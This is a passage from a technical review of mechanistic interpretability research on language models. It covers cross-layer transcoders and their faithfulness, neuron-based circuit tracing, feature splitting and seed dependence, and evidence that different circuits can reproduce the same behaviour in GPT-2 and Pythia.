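Both results fit the theory, but we would also expect them to some extent if CLTs worked as intended. A CLT that merges a chain of copies will represent the concept with a single feature at the layer where the chain begins, and attribute the whole effect to that feature. These measurements therefore can't distinguish a legitimate merger from a shortcut. The comparison in Gemma is also less controlled, because the two dictionaries came from different groups.

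For example, Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT License, a short and widely copied software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One group promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", but they connect mostly to features in the first two layers, and the graph has no counterpart to the verb-list group.

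The per-layer graph suggests that the model produces a memorized word by using its general knowledge of grammar and adding a correction for this particular text, whereas the CLT graph suggests that the model looks the word up without using general circuits.

To find out whether the verb-list features are real, Lange and colleagues tested them on other text. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 comparison prompts. Steering against them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". It produced similar changes, such as "publishing", on an invented licence.

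These experiments make it unlikely that the features are purely artifacts of the per-layer transcoders, and a CLT graph that omits these features leaves out something that can affect the answer. The experiments do not show which account of memorization is right. Lange and colleagues concede that the model might use a lookup table here and that the per-layer transcoders might add a step the model does not take.

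Another reader objected that the case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature, as any dictionary can. The researchers replied that the penalty makes CLTs miss intermediate features in particular. One prompt isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Counting the missing intermediate features over many prompts could be, but that would require an independent way of knowing which features belong in each computation.

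Shabalin and Piotrowski add some preliminary support. They found that in two open-source CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. But resemblance to one neuron is an imperfect sign of faithfulness, because a real feature may be spread over several neurons.

The perturbation tests in the 18-layer model, however, suggest that CLTs don't skip many steps that per-layer transcoders keep. If they did, they should respond less faithfully to perturbations, but Ameisen and colleagues found that the two kinds agreed with the original model about equally well in direction. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. Neither kind is clearly more faithful on this evidence, so a per-layer graph can't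 serve as the ground truth for checking a CLT graph.

Lange and colleagues propose several remedies. The simplest is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that a feature writing to four layers is penalized as much as four features that each write to one. They had not tested this, and a researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. Another remedy is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

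### The "greater than" circuit in GPT-2

Replacement models can also be compared with circuits that researchers found by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons that together promote two-digit years above the starting year and suppress years below it.

The interpretability company Goodfire tried to recover this mechanism with a CLT, and *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the attempt. The CLT has about 590,000 features, of which 79 are active on an average token. The replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%, similar to Anthropic's result. The researchers drew a graph for the year 1711, selected the features that contributed most to the likely answers, and measured how much each contributed to every possible answer as they varied the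 starting year.

Many of the features were clearly relevant, but they did not divide up the task in the same way as the neurons:

| Feature | Starting years for which it contributes | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributor to "18" | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| Narrow range | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single year | 11 only | Around 11 |
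| Opposing | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| Parity | Odd years | Even numbers |

The largest contributor would promote 62 even after a starting year of 1790, so it can't make the comparison alone. The features for a narrow range or a single year look like entries in a lookup table. The parity feature was also active on words such as "and" in "pros and cons", so the researchers suggested that it represents contrast in general.

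This could mean that the CLT replaced a general mechanism with many special cases, as in the XOR network. But Goodfire selected all the features from one prompt, which favours features specific to 1711, whereas the earlier study combined results from many prompts. Each feature was also measured in isolation, and several narrow features might together perform the same general comparison. The replication therefore shows that a CLT can find relevant features without specially designed experiments, but it does not establish whether the CLT follows the same steps as GPT-2.

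Addition raises a similar question. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues contrast the lookup features in attribution graphs with evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. They suggest that transcoders "shatter" such shapes because training rewards preserving information but not geometry. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as partly compatible, with the features acting as coarse and fine versions of the same method.

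Olah separates two complaints about the features. If they approximate a smooth curve with many small pieces, they may be faithful but needlessly complicated. If they get the answer in a way the model does not, they are wrong. We cannot tell these cases apart from a graph for one sum, because they differ in how the answer changes from one sum to the next.

### What an intervention adds

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. Researchers study the substitute because it is easier to handle, and apply their conclusions to the original on the assumption that the two are alike. If matching output is the only evidence of likeness, any two mechanisms with the same output count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing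 in the other.

Interventions improve on this because researchers observe the result in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the graph had misrepresented the computation, the predicted answer would probably not have appeared. Šekrst and Geld therefore treat the experiment as the best available standard, but they note that the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. In their view, the experiment reduces the problem but does not remove it.

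The XOR network shows how large the remaining gap can be. Suppose a researcher tests the one-step feature that writes 1 to $e$, $g$ and $i$ by removing everything it writes, at both layers, from the original network. The answer $i$ falls from 1 to 0, as the one-step graph predicts. The experiment seems to confirm the graph, even though it leaves out the second step.

A researcher can find the mistake by removing only what the feature writes at the first layer, $e$ and $g$, and letting the second layer respond. In the one-step graph, the feature writes $i$ directly, so $i$ should stay at 1. In the original network, $i$ falls to 0 because the second layer has nothing left to add up. But a researcher who checks only whether the answer falls when the feature is suppressed would count this result as support for the graph too. The researcher can detect the missing step this way only by working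 out beforehand what the graph predicts for each layer.

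## Learned features or the model's own neurons

A CLT can skip a real step, as it did with the XOR network, because its features belong to a second network trained to be sparse as well as accurate. A graph built on neurons can't make this error, since every neuron is part of the original computation. Most researchers gave up on neurons around 2023, when they seemed too hard to interpret, but several groups went back to them in 2026.

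### What a unit should do

A good unit for a circuit should matter on few inputs, so that the circuit for any one output is small enough to read. It should have a short description that predicts when it is active and what it does. Its causal role should be stable, so that strengthening it has a similar effect on different prompts. It also shouldn't depend on the random initialization of a second network trained to learn the features, because repeating the analysis may then produce a different circuit.

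These demands can conflict. A dictionary with one feature for every text in its training data would be as sparse as possible, and every feature would have an exact description, but none would apply to a new prompt. At the other extreme, the entries of the residual stream don't depend on a second network, but nearly all are nonzero on every token.

A readable description is also weaker evidence than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A description is therefore stronger evidence if the same procedure produces no plausible descriptions for an untrained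 network.

### The case for learned features

In 2023, few neurons seemed to have any short description. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, cites two results from that year. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

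In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared features from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders with thresholded neurons. They set every neuron activation below a chosen value to zero, because strong activations are easier to interpret, and repeated this for many values. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error, sparsity and two automated interpretability scores, and both beat the neurons by a wide margin. CLTs also did best on the graph measures, where the largest gain came from switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs.

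This shows that strongly active neurons alone are a poor substitute for the MLPs. It is weaker evidence against neurons in general, because activations below the threshold count as missing. A graph with every neuron would have no reconstruction error but far more nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the comparison for leaving out such a graph.

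### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Feature splitting, which left the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku without a general "say during" feature, also makes graphs hard to compare. Each narrow feature may be easy to interpret, but the graphs for two prompts will contain different features, and a researcher can't tell from the graphs alone whether the model did the same thing on both.

Feature absorption occurs when a narrow feature replaces a broad one on some of the inputs that the broad one should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for U.S. cities and another for New York. On a text about New York, the sparsity penalty is lower if only one of them is active. Training can do this by adding the U.S.-city direction to the New York feature's output, so that the city feature can stay at zero. The city feature then becomes what Ameisen and colleagues describe as a feature for U.S. cities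 except New York and Los Angeles. As a result, a graph for a prompt about Chicago has a U.S.-cities node that a graph for New York lacks, even if the model treats both cities the same way.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. In one test, on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them.

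The same effect appeared in three models and with several kinds of SAE. Even at equal sparsity, ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features.

The unmatched features aren't necessarily wrong, since two dictionaries may divide the same activity differently or learn different parts of a larger set of features. But it is hard to claim a feature is part of the model if it disappears when the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Their study covers SAEs, so the figure for CLTs could be higher or lower.

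Supernodes, which are groups of features, are the usual remedy for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by their activating texts, their token effects or their edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They wanted the features in each group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Grouping features this way takes a lot of work and, as they acknowledge, probably loses information.

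Grouping also means that the researcher, not just the dictionary, decides what the units are. It helps less with absorption. The New York feature could join a "U.S. city" supernode, but only if the researcher already knows that the feature carries that meaning. Other proposals build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. "Matryoshka" SAEs, for example, are meant to hold broad and narrow features side by side.

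### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers have treated either the hidden values of an MLP or the entries of its output vector as neurons. Each hidden value passes through the nonlinear function separately, and each output entry is a weighted sum of the results. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with learned features used the output entries.

The hidden values are a more natural choice than the entries of the output vector because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden value separately, and nothing comparable acts on the output entries. ReLU turns hidden values of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, but if we rotated the pair by 45 degrees, applied ReLU and rotated it back, we would get 1 and −1.

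Arora and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Circuits of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output entries. With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons.

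A different scoring method, RelP, closed this gap. The score of a neuron $v$ is

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in its activation between the two sentences, and $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the logit difference between the two verb forms in a simplified version of the model. This version freezes attention patterns and simplifies normalization and the MLPs as the R-lens does. It needs one backward pass, against ten for integrated gradients in this study.

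With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers ran these tests on the original model, so the simplification affected which neurons they chose but not how they scored the circuit. They averaged out only the other neurons and left the attention layers running, so the 200 neurons account for what the MLPs contribute to agreement, not for the whole mechanism.

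The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Among the top thousand neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A person can read a list of 200 neurons, but a diagram with that many edges is too large to read.

They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total for the top five logits. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups in Anthropic's earlier graph.

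Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Finding a similar circuit in a different model with different units makes it less likely that either graph is an artifact. But the match partly reflects selection, because the researchers knew the categories in advance and set aside more than 200 neurons. They also chose the steering strength for each group.

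The best evidence that a neuron has a stable role comes from an experiment that scaled one "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Changing this neuron therefore had the same kind of effect on many prompts, which most steering experiments on a single graph can't establish.

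### Grouping neurons automatically

Neurons in a circuit also need to be grouped into supernodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping with two profiles for each neuron. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. The algorithm measures how similar two neurons are on each profile and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only if both are high. If two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 on inputs and 0.1 on outputs, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

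This mostly prevents the algorithm from grouping neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. On the capitals questions with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposing effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were not well separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for clearly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also had to choose the number of groups. The boundaries between supernodes are therefore partly arbitrary even without manual grouping.

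For inputs, scores predicted from the automatic labels had an average correlation of about 0.77 with the real scores, almost the same as for human labels. For outputs, the average correlation was 0.81 for automatic labels and 0.65 for human ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automatic labels, because the system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

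### How many neurons have one job

In most current models, a neuron multiplies two signals. Its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $x$ is the vector that the MLP reads and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two weight vectors. The first factor acts as a gate. If $g \cdot x$ is 3 and $u \cdot x$ is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If $g \cdot x$ is −5 instead, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only 0.07. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two directions, positive and negative, and researchers often describe these two poles separately.

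Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes earlier poor results to weak tools and to architectures that left the later layers of networks disorganized.

Cammarata tested this on the image model InceptionV1 by retraining improved versions of the network at the same size and on the same data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also withdraws its example of a car feature spread across dog neurons, arguing that no later neuron uses the combination.

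The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" later in training, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay treats such a neuron as having one job with offshoots, while someone who saw only the final texts might count two. Cammarata says the figure changes with this choice and with how many weak activations one includes, and calls the account a working hypothesis.

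*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from Goodfire, gives more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

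They then used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, and simulating the activations token by token is harder. When the neuron was removed, filling in simulated values for its strong activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

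Most neurons had a single computational role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their results apply mainly to the strongest few percent of activations in each direction. Within that range, the results are better evidence than a plausible label, because a description has to predict something.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far the sparsity result extends, pointing out that the Goodfire test left untouched one shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the proportion of neurons kept in the test from about 8% to 18%, although a better ranking of all neurons lowers the proportion needed for the same loss to 12%.

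They also measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

By comparison, the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has only 235 active features per token. The two counts don't measure the same thing, since the CLT reproduces its model much less accurately than a 2.9% rise in loss would allow. But a small fraction of a model's neurons may still be far too many for anyone to inspect. The study does not test whether those neurons have clear meanings, so Cammarata's 90% estimate still lacks an independent check.

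Earlier evidence against neurons comes from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that older architectures were the problem. Arora and colleagues also suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts may have made newer models sparser, though they don't test this.

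### What activates a neuron and what it adds

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a standard polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this example to show why researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it.

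The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open, so the neuron adds the opposite of its output vector. A researcher who looked only at the vector would swap the promoted and suppressed tokens, and would list "John" as suppressed when the neuron in fact promotes it.

A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs, but it always writes the same vector, apart from its size and sign. If it contributed to two unrelated concepts, that vector would have to mix them, and the neuron would add both whenever either was needed. Shone and Dunlap looked for such mixtures with the Jacobian lens and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

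This result answers a narrower question than whether neurons are polysemantic. The two Johns share only a name, but the method treats them as one concept because the neuron writes the same thing for both. The neuron's activity can therefore explain why the model outputs "John", but it can't show that the model used its knowledge of the Gospels, because the neuron would also be active for the password program. The example also comes from near the end of the model, where output vectors are easiest to interpret.

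Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This helps with tracing because researchers can compare neurons from different layers without first translating between them. Facts were less concentrated, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore tend to underestimate those neurons' importance, as it does with redundant features.

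Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity search. These results suggest that neurons can be useful without a dictionary, although a good detector or steering vector is not necessarily the right unit for explaining a circuit.

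### What neurons don't solve

Using the model's own neurons avoids the problems of training a second network. The neurons' outputs add up exactly to the MLP's output, so there is no reconstruction error, and the neurons don't depend on a second network's random seed. Researchers can also follow the same neurons throughout a model's training, whereas a learned dictionary may need retraining as the model changes.

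The edges of a neuron graph are less reliable than its nodes because RelP still calculates them in a simplified version of the model that is valid for one prompt. A threshold also removes most neurons from the graph, as it did in the Dallas circuit. This leaves gaps much like those error nodes leave, except that researchers can go back and examine the missing neurons.

Labels remain a problem too. Arora and colleagues took the texts that most strongly activated a sample of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced each activation back to earlier tokens. The preceding eight tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, so a label based on nearby words can miss the cause. The description of one "say Austin" neuron in the Dallas circuit mentions only words ending in "un".

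Because RelP freezes attention patterns, a neuron graph is no better than a feature graph at explaining why a head attended to "Dallas". The neuron graph also omits neurons whose inactivity allowed the answer.

None of these studies compares CLT features with the full set of neurons on the same model using the same tracing method, which would be the fairest test. Anthropic may be less likely to run this test now. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the company's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models into components and towards research with more immediate uses in safety.

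It is also unclear how well the neuron results hold on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. The scrambled request for malicious software would be a good case to try. A neuron graph would show the model's own neurons where the CLT graph had mostly error nodes, but the neurons' usual descriptions might not fit such text.

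## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Neurons remove the dependence on a second network, but researchers still have to choose which neurons and connections belong in a circuit. They usually defend the choice by showing that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. To get from there to a claim about the mechanism, they need a further premise:

1. This circuit reproduces the behaviour.
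2. No other circuit would reproduce it equally well.
3. Therefore this circuit is the mechanism.

The second premise is hard to test because even a network with 100 connections has about 10<sup>30</sup> subsets of connections. Most of the evidence collected since 2025 counts against the premise.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of size by studying tiny networks. One computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

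They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron computes OR if we count values of 1 or more as true, and AND if we count only 2 as true. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as the gates that follow also fit their neurons and the whole circuit still computes XOR. The 85 circuits averaged 536 acceptable interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

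Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values can differ. When a and b are both true, both intermediate values are true in the first formula and false in the second.

To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers replace one of the algorithm's intermediate values with the value from another input, make the matching change to the neurons thought to hold that value, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 formulas they had listed for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and they found 159 ways of placing the formulas in the network. A perfect result on this test therefore did not show which algorithm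 the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These counts are lower bounds because the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the smallest circuit did not single one out.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This result is more encouraging for language models, which have to do far more with their weights than compute a few gates. But the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates, and nobody can count the explanations of a full-sized model to check whether the number keeps falling.

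### A second circuit in GPT-2

Researchers can still look for another circuit that produces the same behaviour as a particular one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John" in GPT-2 small. They represented the model as attention heads and MLP layers joined by about 32,500 edges. They found the first circuit by training a mask to keep few edges while preserving the right answers. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

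| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

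The last row of the table shows why a standard check would miss the second circuit. Without circuit A, the model does no better than guessing between the two names, which suggests that A is necessary. Yet the remaining model contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, and B alone gets every answer right. Either the 96 missing edges matter a great deal, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere with B. Either way, a circuit can pass the check even when another circuit can produce the same behaviour.

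The two circuits share 64% of their heads and MLP layers, so they differ more in how their components are connected than in which components they use. The penalty causes part of the low overlap in edges, since two runs that differed only in their random seed shared 18.5% of their edges.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on the standard they have to meet. These circuits only have to score the right name above the wrong one. With another discovery method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% under a similar standard, but 34% when the circuits had to match GPT-2's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues think the stricter standard makes the circuits look more stable than they are, because it favours edges unrelated to the task. It may also rule out circuits that get the right answer in a way the model does not.

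Their smallest circuit seems to be an example of this. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, the circuit is right 86.7% of the time. The head is McDougall and colleagues' copy suppression head, which lowers the logits of words already in the text. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, it should attend equally to every earlier token. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" about twice as much, and "Mary" would win. If this is right, the circuit works by counting names, whereas in the full model the same head normally attends to particular names and lowers the logit of "Mary".

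### The existence proof

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rival circuits should be common. It treats each edge as adding a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of the effects of its edges. Suppose a model has $E$ edges, a circuit uses $s$ of them, and no edge changes any logit by more than $B$. If we round the results to multiples of a small step $\delta$, the number of different results is at most

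$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of logits to match over all prompts. The number of possible circuits is $\binom{E}{s}$. If this is larger than $K$, at least two circuits must have the same rounded result. Ten edges, for example, give 252 circuits of five edges each, so if there are only 100 possible results, some circuits must coincide.

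Circuits with the same rounded result might be nearly identical, so the proof requires enough circuits for each result that they can't all overlap heavily with one another. The last step shows that similar logits give the same answer if the model's top token leads by a margin $\gamma$ and every logit moves by less than $\gamma/2$, because that token then stays in first place.

The argument leaves out normalization and assumes that effects add up linearly, which is only roughly true when a researcher removes 96% of a model's edges. It also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption.

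Above all, the main theorem assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap and matching effects exist. The counting condition is meant to guarantee this, but it becomes much harder to meet as the number of prompts grows. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, giving 156 edges for GPT-2 small and fewer than 10<sup>46</sup> circuits of any one size. Even if every logit had ten possible rounded values, the condition would fail for more than 45 logits, such as those of two names on 23 prompts. The finer graph used in the experiments allows more circuits. Still, the circuits that Chen and colleagues found are better evidence than the proof.

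### 75 circuits for one copying task

Finding many circuits does not show that a model has many mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. It used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated tokens, then "A B C", and must continue with "D".

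The task was the same in all five conditions. Four conditions each used tokens from one band, grouped by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. For each model and condition, the researchers drew three sets of prompts and extracted a circuit using each set, for 75 circuits in total. Their method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

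In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were consistently bigger than circuits for common ones. Circuits from the same frequency band also shared more edges than circuits from different bands. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

The differences in structure had little effect on performance, however. The researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a core, added the edges found only for one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the largest model, it rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over:

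| Model | Edges shared, same band | Edges shared, different bands | Benefit carried over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

The edges found in all five conditions recovered between 14% (in the largest model) and 71% (in the smallest) of the full circuits' accuracy. But the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions therefore makes the shared part of the circuits look much smaller than it is.

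Much of the variation comes from the extraction method. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, although these circuits performed equally well on one another's prompts. The redundant circuit $\min(f_1+f_2, 1)$ shows how this can happen. With both features at 1, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, and then has to keep the other. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC by changing only the arbitrary order in which it went through the heads of a layer.

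### Would the tests have found a real difference?

Similar performance across bands would mean little if these tests could not detect separate mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the memorized answers, which confirmed that these models used different parts for the two rules.

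In all six, the same procedure detected the difference. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, and circuits for different rules shared 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore recognize mechanisms that are this cleanly separated. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms competing inside an ordinary pretrained model may be harder to tell apart.

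They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

In the copying task, the circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. This advantage was no longer significant when the researchers ablated edges with zeros or averages, but zero ablation reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, so a weak specialization is hard to rule out. The study also covers only one family of models and one way of varying the prompts.

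### One computation in several subgraphs

One reply to the argument from non-uniqueness is that different sets of edges may carry the same computation, and these results support it. The core of the Pythia circuits contains a large share of the heads that copy by induction, and in the 1-billion-parameter model it contains every head the researchers labelled an induction head. The claim that Pythia copies by induction can therefore be true even though no particular list of edges is the right one.

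The GPT-2 results also fit this reply. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the task with Mary and John, with only 11 edges common to them all, and they take this as evidence against a shared mechanism. Yet with those 11 edges alone, the model was right more than 90% of the time. No single edge is indispensable, but the circuits have more in common than one would expect from so few shared edges.

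Equal accuracy does not establish that two circuits compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues got somewhat better evidence by replacing the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with swaps within a band.

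But the swaps worked best late in the models, for instance at layer 21 of 24, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. They show that rare and common tokens lead to interchangeable states near the end, and provide less evidence about earlier steps.

The reply also doesn't help with the XOR network, where the rival explanations included different algorithms with different intermediate values. The tests therefore didn't establish which computation the network performs.

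### How the score depends on the test

All of these comparisons assume that we can say how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published for the task with Mary and John. The original score was 87%, meaning that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the names. The score changed with details that papers often mention only in passing:

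| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit, not whole components | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt, not an average | Lower |
| Ablate at all token positions, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

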